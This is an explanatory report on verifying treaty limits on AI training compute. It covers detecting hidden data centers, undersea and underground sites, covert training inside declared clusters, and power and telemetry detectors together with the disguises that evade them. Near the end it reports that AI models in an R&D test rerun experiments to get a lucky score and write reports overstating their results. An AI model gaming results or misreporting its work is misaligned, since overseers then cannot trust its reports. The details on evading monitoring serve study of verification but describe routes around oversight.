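power of computing equipment = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead is a small allowance for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. For one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow given in a permit for the building implies about 212 MW. They were much further off with Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, where they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI thinks 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

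By December 3, 2026, its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database had opened only 13 months earlier, with just over a dozen sites. An intelligence agency with better satellites, intercepted messages and a larger staff should do better.

But this is weak evidence about hidden sites, because most of these owners weren't hiding. The sites are also very large. Epoch AI puts the combined capacity of 99 of them at 20.4 GW, an average of about 206 MW. It says that many data centers below 100 MW are missing from its data and could add up to a lot of compute. Coverage is worst where governments and companies publish least. Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a presentation of Epoch AI's data, notes that only three of 86 sites are Chinese and attributes this to the limits of open sources.

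### How small a site can get before it disappears

Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what would be visible at sites of several sizes, mainly by asking what kind of cooling each would need and how many ordinary buildings use the same kind. The power figures below use their assumption of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Ordinary buildings with similar equipment | Can outsiders find it if nobody hides it? |
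|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large banks of cooling units | Few | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly very large ones | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets | Much harder |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings | Not by its appearance |

The change between 10,000 and 1,000 occurs because cooling towers pay for themselves only above 5 to 10 MW. The computing hall of a 10 MW site needs only about 2,000 square meters, and very few buildings that small have cooling towers, so a row of them beside one looks odd. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A 1 MW site has no towers, and a 0.1 MW site fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

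Electricity records become less useful at about the same sizes. A data center draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. At 10 MW, this steady load stands out to a power company, but the company would still have to distinguish the site from smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. A 0.1 MW site would be harder to notice because millions of ordinary customers each have a similar load. A site with its own power plant might not appear in the records.

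All of this assumes nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Horinger, at 81,000, is in the same range. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that the effect of concealment has been little studied and is very uncertain.

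The evidence for the 10 MW floor is thin, even for sites that nobody is trying to hide. It comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the classifier detected every site in the sample above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample apparently had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the floor could be anywhere in that range.

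How far to trust a perfect score depends on the number of sites above 10 MW, which Koopmanschap and Barten don't give. If there were 20, a classifier that finds only 86% of such sites would have about a 5% chance of finding them all (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). If there were 100, a classifier that finds 97% would have about the same chance. They also don't give a false-alarm rate, the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centers. They acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis, and that more effort or secret methods might reveal smaller sites.

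The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious, and warns that even sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, the main focus of its study, may look too generic to identify without knowing the location beforehand. It calls automated detection "primarily conceptual at present", mostly because data centers are hard to tell from other industrial buildings and a good model would need a very large number of training images.

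Clymer's result and this warning are compatible, because recognizing a data center in a picture of the right place is much easier than finding one in a whole country. Ten megawatts is probably a fair estimate of the smallest site an analyst with a tip can confirm. Without a tip, the minimum size is likely to be higher, but nobody has measured it.

Even a detection floor of 10 MW is low enough for some of the proposed bans but far too high for others. A 10 MW site with 10,000 H100s would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP but only three days to reach 10^24.

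The floor is also a limit on power, so the amount of computing that fits below it depends on how efficient the chips are. Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, and at that rate 10 MW would run fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. At the rate of improvement that Scher and Thiergart cite, chips made four years after the H100 might provide 65,000 on the same 10 MW.

### One secret site among thirty thousand

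Even a method that hardly ever misses can bury its users in false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. Suppose that one of 30,000 is secretly training a forbidden model, and that a search method always flags the guilty site but also flags 1% of the innocent ones. (The 1% is made up, since there is no published figure.) The method would then flag

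30,000 × 1% = 300

innocent sites along with the guilty one. The chance that any particular flagged site is the right one would be 1 in 301, or about 0.3%. If all of them were in one country, inspectors limited to 20 challenge inspections a year would need 15 years to visit them.

This is much less of a problem for larger sites. The same estimate puts the number of data centers above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325, so the same method would produce only 3 to 13 false leads, few enough for an intelligence agency to investigate each one. Size therefore matters so much both because the equipment at larger sites is easier to see and because there are fewer false leads to check.

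Outsiders with a list of declared sites can rule out most data centers. But a secret site may not look like a data center, so they may also have to search ordinary buildings. In a search of a million buildings, a 1% false-alarm rate would give 10,000 false leads.

If investigators could also check the 300 innocent sites against electricity records, and this check wrongly flagged 1% of them too, only three would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten call images and power records independent. This is reasonable for missed sites, since a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power. But false alarms are less independent. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same chillers as a 1 MW data center, and the large ones also draw power around the clock, so both methods would tend to flag them and more than three sites would remain.

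Blind search trials could replace these made-up numbers. An organizer would choose a region, compile a complete list of its data centers with help from power companies, and keep the list secret. Several teams would then search satellite images of the region and submit every site they thought was a data center. Comparing their answers with the list would give the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for data centers of each size.

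The trials would need to be fairly large. To show with 95% confidence that a method finds at least 95% of sites of a certain size, a team would have to test it on 59 such sites and miss none (0.95^59 ≈ 0.05). To show that the false-alarm rate was below 0.1%, the team would have to examine about 3,000 ordinary buildings without a false alarm. There are enough data centers above 10 MW for such trials, though perhaps not in any one region. A later round should include sites that someone has tried to disguise. Only a government could easily arrange that, and it might not want to publish the results.

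### Under water and under ground

A state might try to avoid satellites by putting its chips where there is no building to photograph. The most detailed study of such a site, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026), examines whether a state could train AI on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, and whether anyone would notice.

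Nobody has built an underwater data center close to the 150 to 200 MW that the training run would need. Microsoft kept a capsule with 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and it drew 0.24 MW. In May 2026, the Chinese company Highlander was running a partly submerged facility near Shanghai at 2.3 MW. The training run would need at least 65 times as much. Teague and colleagues think a state could supply the power through a submarine cable, and seawater makes cooling easier than on land.

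Repairs would be the hard part of running an undersea data center. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have about 47 interruptions a day, or one every half hour. Technicians fix many common faults by hand, such as by unplugging a network part and plugging it back in or cleaning dust off a fiber cable. They could not do this inside a sealed capsule on the seabed. Microsoft's underwater servers failed at about an eighth of the usual rate, but Teague and colleagues don't expect the same improvement for optical connections. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead of making repairs, but this would take money and time.

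Once such a site was running, outsiders would probably struggle to find it. The sea would usually disperse the heat before it noticeably warmed the surface. Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but only from fairly close by, and ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds.

Building the undersea data center would be much harder to hide. The state would need large pressure-resistant steel vessels. The nearest existing industry is submarine building, and only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines. The state would also need a cable-laying ship. About 60 exist worldwide, perhaps 20 to 30 of which can lay power cables, and as commercial vessels they carry tracking transponders. Satellites can watch both the shipyards and the ships. Work finished before an agreement took effect might escape notice, but repairs would probably keep bringing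 ships back to the same place.

Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely choose an underground site, or one disguised as an ordinary industrial building, than an underwater one. Technicians can walk into either of the first two, and construction attracts less attention than a fleet of specialized ships, but such a site may be easier to detect once it is running. The ranking is plausible, but it is a judgment, since the researchers estimate how well heat and sound would reveal an underwater site and make no similar estimates for the other two.

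There is little other evidence on underground sites. Ordinary satellite cameras could not see the halls, but the state would still have to release the heat somewhere and, if it had to dig, remove the rock. Koopmanschap and Barten think seismic sensors could pick up vibrations from the cooling machinery. The sensors would have to be close to the site, though, so they could help confirm a suspicion but could not be used to search a whole country.

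### What a controller can close off at home

Much of what open-source researchers know about American data centers comes from documents that a government could withhold. If the United States controlled the chip supply, it could build on military land, keep the permits secret and ask the power company to say nothing. At xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, the local utility published the positions of two substations and the power they would supply, which helped analysts estimate how much a third would add. For a secret project, the utility would presumably not publish these details.

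A state that controls the chip supply could also close the airspace over a data center to prevent aerial photography. In 2024 xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus data center, but by April 2025 photographs from a chartered plane showed 35. The plane would not have been allowed to fly over a military site. The Federation of American Scientists notes that satellite images could also have revealed the turbines, but somebody would have had to buy the images and count them.

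Governments also partly control the supply of those images. Epoch AI buys many of its pictures from Vantor, an American company, and the US government could press Vantor not to sell images of certain places. The US government would have less influence over Airbus, which is European, or the European Space Agency, which gives away its Sentinel-2 images.

The state controlling the chip supply would have no such influence over Chinese or Russian government satellites. It could not stop them from passing overhead without attacking them, and a 100 MW building takes long enough to build that they would pass over it many times. Controlling the chip supply therefore makes little difference to whether a rival with good satellites can see a large new site. It makes much more difference for sites of a few megawatts, which satellites may miss.

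Seeing a data center is also less useful when it belongs to the state that controls the chip supply. An ordinary evader has to explain an unregistered data center, but this state can register the site, or exempt it by calling it a military facility. Foreign analysts would know roughly how much power the site used, but they would need other evidence to show that anything forbidden was happening inside.

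One more data center would not look unusual in a country that already has most of the world's AI compute. A new 130 MW hall might attract attention in the middle of a desert, but on a campus that already uses 1,000 MW it would look like a routine expansion, unless the agreement had stopped new construction. If other governments had a list of declared buildings and their power, they could at least ask about any hall missing from it.

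## Whether secret training could run in data centers that are already known

A controller may not need a new data center, because it could run a forbidden training job on chips it has already declared, at a site foreign analysts already know about. Baker and colleagues call this an undeclared use of a declared cluster. An inspector could miss it even after counting every chip in the world correctly, because the chip register would be accurate. The site would also use about as much electricity as before.

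A known data center already has the technicians, cooling and fast connections between chips that a hidden project would have to arrange from scratch. Evidence of secret training also disappears sooner there than at a secret building, which would still be standing when inspectors arrived. Once the training run at a known site has ended, inspectors will find the chips doing permitted work. To detect the run, they need records from the weeks before, kept by someone other than the state.

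### Five percent of a million chips

Suppose a controller declares a fleet of a million H100s and uses 5% of it for training that it doesn't report:

1,000,000 × 5% = 50,000 chips

At 40% of peak speed, these chips do 2 × 10^19 FLOP a second. They would reach 10^24 FLOP, the lowest threshold among the proposed bans, in about 14 hours, and 10^25 in six days. So 5% of this fleet could quickly break a strict ban, but it would need about 19 months to break one set at 10^27.

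The 50,000 chips would draw about 65 MW. A separate site drawing that much power would be well within the range that satellites can detect, but inside the known fleet it is part of the 1,300 MW that outsiders already expect. The missing work would also be hard to spot in the fleet's performance figures. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed but the controller reported 38%, the difference would cover the secret training.

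A smaller run of 10^24 FLOP, spread over 90 days, would take about one in 3,100 of the fleet's chip-hours.

A controller could also combine methods, putting some chips at hidden sites and running some unreported work at known ones. Baker and colleagues point out that two violations, each too small to count as large-scale, could add up to a large-scale one. They suggest setting the limit for each at half the overall limit.

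### How training differs from other work

Much of the permitted work at an AI data center is inference, which means running a finished model to answer people's requests. In training, the chips also run the model, but they then have to work out how each number in it should change, share the results with one another and update the model. Every chip has to wait for the slowest one before starting the next step.

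During training, the chips all work hard together, then all slow down while they exchange results, so the data center's power use rises and falls with them. Scher and Thiergart cite the training of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, during which the data center's power use jumped by tens of megawatts almost instantly.

Network traffic can also help distinguish training from answering users. During training, groups of chips working on different batches of data must constantly share their results, while groups answering different users don't need to communicate. Scher and Thiergart warn that advances in distributed training could make this difference less useful.

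The distinction between training and inference is also less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Writing the answers is inference, even though the purpose is training.

Inspectors could instead rely on activity logs. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data produced the result. Special start-up software would stop the operator from skipping or deleting certificates. The certificates would give inspectors the most direct view of the work, but only if nobody broke the chip's security.

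Inspectors can test a declaration by re-running part of it. The operator hands over the code, the data and some intermediate results. The inspectors then pick a segment at random, run it on chips they trust and compare the results. A match is good evidence that the declared job took place, although Baker and colleagues want further tests to catch faked results. To rule out other work on the same chips, inspectors also have to check that the declared jobs account for nearly all of the chips' time and electricity. If some of the capacity went to secret work, the declared jobs would seem to have run too slowly or used too much power.

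### A power meter for the whole site

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham examined whether a meter on a data center's power supply could detect the rhythm of training. They had no measurements from a real site with many chips, so they simulated both the site and the meter. Each simulated training step takes about a second, but the timing drifts, as it would in a real run when chips overheat and network links get congested. To follow the changing frequency, the researchers used a tracking method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches.

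The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, while wrongly flagging 1% of recordings in which inference had replaced the main training run. The meter could be quite simple, but it had to take a reading at least twice a second, with each reading averaging the power over no more than half a second, so an electricity bill or even a reading every minute would not be enough.

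A 1% false-alarm rate on five-minute recordings would mean about three false alarms a day at a site with no secret training. When the researchers combined a whole day's recordings, they got three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. The most effective disguise they tried escaped a day of monitoring in 13% of simulated runs, but in small-scale tests, training with that disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result.

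The meter detects work that repeats at regular intervals, whether or not that work is training. The researchers also tested more elaborate detectors on other periodic work, including a non-AI calculation and inference requests arriving in waves. The detectors classified at least 97% of these recordings as training. A site might also have permission to train small models, which is periodic work too. An alarm would therefore justify inspecting a site but not accusing its owner.

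Inspectors would also have an easier task in the simulation than in the example of the million-chip fleet. The simulation's main training run uses 90% of the site's AI power, so the result may not carry over to a run that uses 5%. Separate meters on each hall or row of servers would help, though inspectors would have to go inside to install them.

### Measurements closer to the chips

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 AI models and did 25 other things, such as sitting idle. Their software distinguished training from inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The easiest part of training to recognize was the update at the end of each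 step, when the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less power.

The inspector owns the probe, so the operator can't simply send false readings. But someone has to install the probe inside the server, and Gargiulo and Kulp think inspectors would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

Nvidia chips also report their own power use, temperature, memory use and similar data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised workloads. It did better on training that used several chips together, detecting at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because any large training run uses thousands of chips, but their largest test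 used only eight.

Even a small error rate matters in a large fleet. Rahman and Tajdari's software wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work. In the million-chip example, it might flag 49,000 of the 50,000 chips used for secret training, along with 29,000 chips doing other work. Inspectors would probably still notice, because a fleet with no secret training would produce only about 31,000 flags. But they would not notice 320 extra flags, and 320 H100s could break the strictest ban in 90 days.

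All this assumes the readings are genuine. An operator who controls the software could send inspectors false ones, and the secure hardware needed to prevent this doesn't exist yet.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 24, 2026) describes the newest method. The method records the current an H200 draws during permitted work and flags anything that doesn't match, so inspectors don't need examples of forbidden training or of the ways an operator might disguise it. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a million chips would produce more than 100,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

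They would also need to make the reference recordings on the operator's own hardware. If they left out a kind of permitted work by mistake, they would soon find out from the constant false alarms. If someone deliberately corrupted the recordings, the method could miss hidden training without raising any alarm. A controller that makes the recordings for its own sites could therefore make this method useless.

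| Method | Tested on | Result | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter on the site's power supply | Simulated site | Detected at least 96% of undisguised training | The power supply, with readings at least twice a second |
| Probe on a chip's power cables | One H200 | 97% accuracy | The inside of the server |
| The chip's own readings | Nine types of Nvidia chip | 98.2% accuracy | The chip's data, protected against forgery |
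| Comparison with recorded work | One H200 | Flagged at least 99.9% of training recordings | The inside of the server, and earlier recordings of permitted work |

### Adding up the electricity

Inspectors could also estimate the total work the chips did, whatever kind it was, and compare it with the operator's declarations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, found that measuring electricity use sets only a loose limit on hidden work. Every calculation uses electricity, but the amount per operation depends on the precision of the numbers and even on their values. On an Nvidia A100, the most energy-intensive operations they measured used about 25 times as much energy as the least intensive, so the same electricity use is consistent with very different amounts of computing.

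They then calculated how much hidden work a meter could fail to rule out, as a share of the chip's capacity for the declared kind of work. With only a meter and a confirmed number format, the worst case was between 41% and 116%. The share can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work.

If inspectors could also re-run the declared work under the same conditions, and made some favorable assumptions about the hidden work, the limit would fall to 5.9%, which is still above the 5% in the million-chip example. Inspectors can't yet reach that limit, because a fair comparison requires knowing a chip's clock speed, and they have no ready way to check it from outside. The measurements come from individual chips, and nobody has worked out the limit for a whole data center, where an operator could choose how to divide the work among thousands of chips.

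### Sites that inspectors may not enter

Every method in the table needs equipment at the site or data from inside it, so none can be carried out by satellite. A controller could refuse both at sites it calls military or classified. A refusal would look suspicious at a commercial data center, but other governments would learn very little from one at a military base, since an honest government would probably refuse there too.

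Observers could still estimate an exempt site's power from its cooling equipment. That would be of some use in enforcing a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP, since a 130 MW site full of H100s would need 290 days to reach that limit. It would be almost no use if the limit were 10^24 FLOP, which the same site could reach in seven hours.

A controller might prefer to keep the secret work at commercial sites anyway, because they have far more chips. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated that the US government could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled the private sector's compute and spent about the same share of the economy on AI as it did on the Apollo program. That run would be about 500 times as large as the largest one known when they wrote.

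That project would need around 27 million H100-equivalents and 7.4 GW of power, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho didn't expect power to be the main obstacle, because companies were already planning to add 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027. They estimated that even without extra power, pooling the existing compute would give the government four to five times as much as the largest single project had.

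The estimate dates from July 2025 and assumes plenty of money and political support. A war over Taiwan could cut off the chips. Berg and Ho leave open how secret the project would be, and nobody could hide all of it. But 5% of 27 million H100-equivalents is 1.35 million, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in about three weeks. That is nearly as many as the 1.5 million that the AI Futures Project thinks China could hide, and all of them would be on the register.

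### A site does not show which models it has trained

A foreign government might know exactly how many chips a site had and still know little about the models trained there. In 2026 the leading AI companies have stronger models than those they have released, so their public products don't show how capable their best models are. Baker and colleagues describe "a large leap" between finding a data center and determining how its owner uses it. They note that testing public products would miss any model used only in private, and that a dishonest developer might recognize the test and change how the model responded.

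Companies test models for months before release and keep some for their own research, so an unreleased model isn't suspicious in itself. If a spy reported that an American company had a much better model than its public one, other governments would still need to know when the company trained it, how much compute it used and whether it had permission.

### What access would settle the matter

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, gives the most complete answer. It describes a system for rival states that don't trust each other. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between servers and turn it into cryptographic commitments, the short codes that Harack and colleagues also rely on. Inspectors would get the codes while the operator kept the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some codes at random, and the operator would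 have to bring the matching data into a secure room. Computers there would re-run the work and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether the work was training.

The operator couldn't substitute innocent data after learning which codes the inspectors had chosen, because the codes wouldn't match. If the records were complete and inspectors recognized forbidden work whenever they checked it, 59 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding secret training that used 5% of chip time. For a run that used only one chip-hour in 3,100, inspectors would need about 9,300 checks for the same chance. The system envisaged in the draft would automatically screen millions of jobs a day.

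The records are complete only if all the relevant traffic passes through the devices. The draft therefore calls for guards or cameras, monitoring of everyone who enters, and random inspections of the equipment. Inspectors would also have to check the wiring, since they couldn't rely on the codes if some chips could communicate by another route. According to the draft, totals such as the share of compute that goes to training would probably not be enough to catch covert development. A site could report a believable total and still have trained a forbidden model.

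The draft also suggests a rule that would help with unreleased models, requiring developers to register a code with at least one independent body for every saved version of a model, including versions saved during training. They wouldn't have to reveal the model itself. If an unregistered version later leaked or turned up in use, other governments would have good evidence that somebody had concealed it.

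In principle, states could build the system from existing parts and add it to data centers already in operation. The draft aims to keep the system's cost below 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors, and ideally below 1%. But the system is still a design, and no one has tested its security against a determined government.

Military sites would remain the hardest to include. Confidential data would never leave the building under this system, which might make some governments more willing to accept it, but they would still have to let foreign inspectors in. If they refused, a treaty could limit the number of chips at exempt sites and have inspectors count the chips as they arrive. With a limit of 1,000 H100s, a state would need about 80 years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the exemption would probably be tolerable under a permissive ban. But under the strictest ban, a state could complete a forbidden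 run on the same chips in 29 days.

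## How efficiency gains and scattered training shrink what must be hidden

A limit of 1,000 chips at exempt sites would also protect less each year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Suppose a model that governments consider dangerous takes 10^27 FLOP to train today, but only 10^26 in a few years. Breaking a ban on 10^27 FLOP runs would take as much compute as before, but developers could train the dangerous model without breaking it. To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the threshold tenfold and look for sites with a tenth as many chips.

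### A formula for the shrinking footprint

Suppose the number of chips needed to reach a fixed ability in a fixed time halves every h months. A project that needs N chips will fit under a detection floor of F chips after

time = h × log2(N ÷ F)

The logarithm is the number of halvings. It takes 3.3 halvings to go from 100,000 chips to 10,000, which is roughly the number in the smallest site that satellites can reliably find. That takes about 27 months if h is 8 months and about 80 months if h is 24.

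The table applies the formula to some of the proposed rules. About 320,000 H100s can perform 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Scher and colleagues would leave 16 H100s unmonitored.

| Fall in what the project needs | Halvings | Time if h is 8 months | Time if h is 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips to 10,000 | 3.3 | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 320,000 chips to 10,000 | 5 | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 10^27 FLOP to 10^24 FLOP | 10 | 6.6 years | 20 years |
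| 320,000 chips to 16 | 14.3 | 9.5 years | 29 years |

Newer chips also do more computing with the same electricity. At the rate Scher and Thiergart cite, 1.6 times more per watt each year, the power needed for a fixed run falls tenfold in about five years:

1 ÷ log10(1.6) ≈ 4.9 years

Halving every 8 months is a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The two gains together come to 4.5 times a year, so the power needed for a given level of ability would fall tenfold in about 18 months. A project that needs 130 MW now would need 13 MW by then.

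Only a project that can get new chips benefits from better hardware. A state that stockpiled chips before a ban has to keep using them, so its power needs would take 27 months to fall tenfold. A state that controls the chip supply decides where new chips go, so it could get the full benefit.

### How fast training methods have improved

Estimates of h usually start from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the number of chips needed would fall from 100,000 to 10,000 in 15 to 48 months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists this result beside a similar one for image recognition (nine months). It also lists a newer estimate that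 better methods have cut the price of reaching a fixed score with open-weight models, which anyone can download, about threefold a year.

Other recent sources give a wider range. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the efficiency gain at roughly twofold to sixfold a year. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses threefold and mentions an estimate of about sixfold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At sixtyfold, the compute needed would halve every two months.

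These estimates partly measure different things. Ho and colleagues measured pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Their rate excludes later improvements, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers. By one estimate, that change alone is equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute, although reasoning models also cost more to run.

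A more basic objection is that efficiency may not improve at a single rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the improvements they tested raised efficiency less than tenfold. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

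Gundlach and colleagues think most of the difference comes from improvements that help more as compute grows. The main example is the transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. In their experiments, it needed about 1/8 of the compute that an older design, the LSTM, needed to reach an easy target, and 1/29 for a harder one. By extrapolation, it would have needed about 1/350 at the scale of 2023's models. Ho and colleagues had considered a similar effect but left it out of their main model because it seemed negligible in their data. Gundlach and colleagues' evidence is more direct, but their largest model had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), thousands of times fewer than the models a ban would cover.

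The experiments found small gains at around 10^16 FLOP, but a hidden project would not necessarily be limited to those gains. Even the strictest proposed ban is set at 10^24 FLOP, and the project would start with the transformer and everything else in the published literature. The result matters more for future progress. If the biggest gains appeared because developers kept adding compute, a project with a fixed number of chips should expect slower gains.

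The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger models that use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each piece of text. These models gain about 63% in efficiency each year relative to the LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, with no yearly gain. The comparison with transformers is the relevant one for a state planning a secret project that starts from today's methods.

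| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Halving time | From 100,000 chips to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett, highest estimate cited | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 5 to 12 months | 15 to 40 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7 times | 8.4 months | 28 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023's scale | 2.1 times | 11 months | 37 months |
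| Gundlach and colleagues, at small scale | at most 1.5 times | at least 20 months | at least 66 months |

Reasonable guesses for the halving time are therefore 8 months for the recent past and 24 months for a project whose compute can't grow.

Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, gives a recent example of progress at a fixed scale. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that the project's newer recipe needs 6.7 times less compute than its earlier one in theory, and made training 3.6 times faster in practice. The gain came within about a year, in runs of around 10^23 FLOP. Some of it came from catching up by adopting mixture of experts, which was already well known.

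In August 2026 the project began a much larger run, which it is documenting publicly. The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) puts the run at about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over three months, on 11 racks of Nvidia hardware. The racks' 792 chips have the computing power of about 1,800 H100s and probably draw less than 2 MW. The run would use nearly three times the compute allowed under the strictest proposed ban, on a site too small for satellites to pick out reliably. A state could copy the method from the public documentation.

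### What a ban would do to the pace

Past efficiency gains came while thousands of people were publishing new methods and compute was growing every year. A strict ban would change both. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that software would improve 1.5 times a year under Scher and colleagues' agreement, compared with three times a year now. The compute needed for a given capability would then take over 20 months to halve, instead of under 8, and 68 months to fall tenfold, instead of 25. The 1.5 figure is an informed assumption, which Rahman chose after corresponding with the people who drafted the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

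Barnett thinks governments would probably need to restrict research to hold AI back for more than a few months. Checking that other states complied would be difficult. A government that won't let inspectors into its military data centers may also refuse to let them check for classified research, whether or not it is doing any.

Gundlach and colleagues expect limits on compute to slow progress even without a research ban. Developers could not make full use of methods that work best at large scale, and might not discover them, since such methods can look unremarkable in small trials. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this as

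ability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. Better methods help until A reaches T, and after that they add nothing until the project gets more chips. A hidden project with a fixed stock would eventually stop improving.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that outcome. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because they expected more compute every year. If a ban ended that expectation, they might look for methods that work well on a few hundred chips, which leading companies have had little reason to study. The old rate of efficiency gains could then be too high or too low as an estimate of progress under a ban.

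A secret project also needs compute for experiments. Marin trained trial models to check that its final run would be stable, and these took only about 1% as much compute as that run. But the recipe they tested came from a year's work, including several earlier runs. A project that copied the recipe rather than inventing its own would avoid most of that work. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The increase coincided with wider use of the company's coding agent and more available compute.

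AI systems might do some of the inventing. In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test that resembles a closed project in some ways (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The institute gave two models 3,000 GPU-hours each, with no internet access, and asked them to devise a better method for the later stages of training. It compared their methods with a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

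GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of that technique's gain, apparently by adapting older methods. Claude Fable 5 got no real gain. Both repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and both wrote reports that overstated how new and useful their methods were. A secret project that relied on such models would need people who could catch this.

More chips alone probably wouldn't have solved the problem. A hidden site with 1,000 chips could supply 3,000 GPU-hours in three hours. Two newer models, which had probably learned about the technique in training, still failed to match the paper's result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by rebuilding part of the technique, while Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. So a secret project can't count on AI to reproduce a published method correctly, much less to replace the published literature.

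*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise finds that agents lack the creativity and judgment for such work. However, Epoch AI's test covers only one technique, and a secret project would have human researchers too. The test's result may also soon be out of date. Owen and Bye say recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. Once AI can do this research well, a hidden project could keep improving its methods while a ban held back everyone else's.

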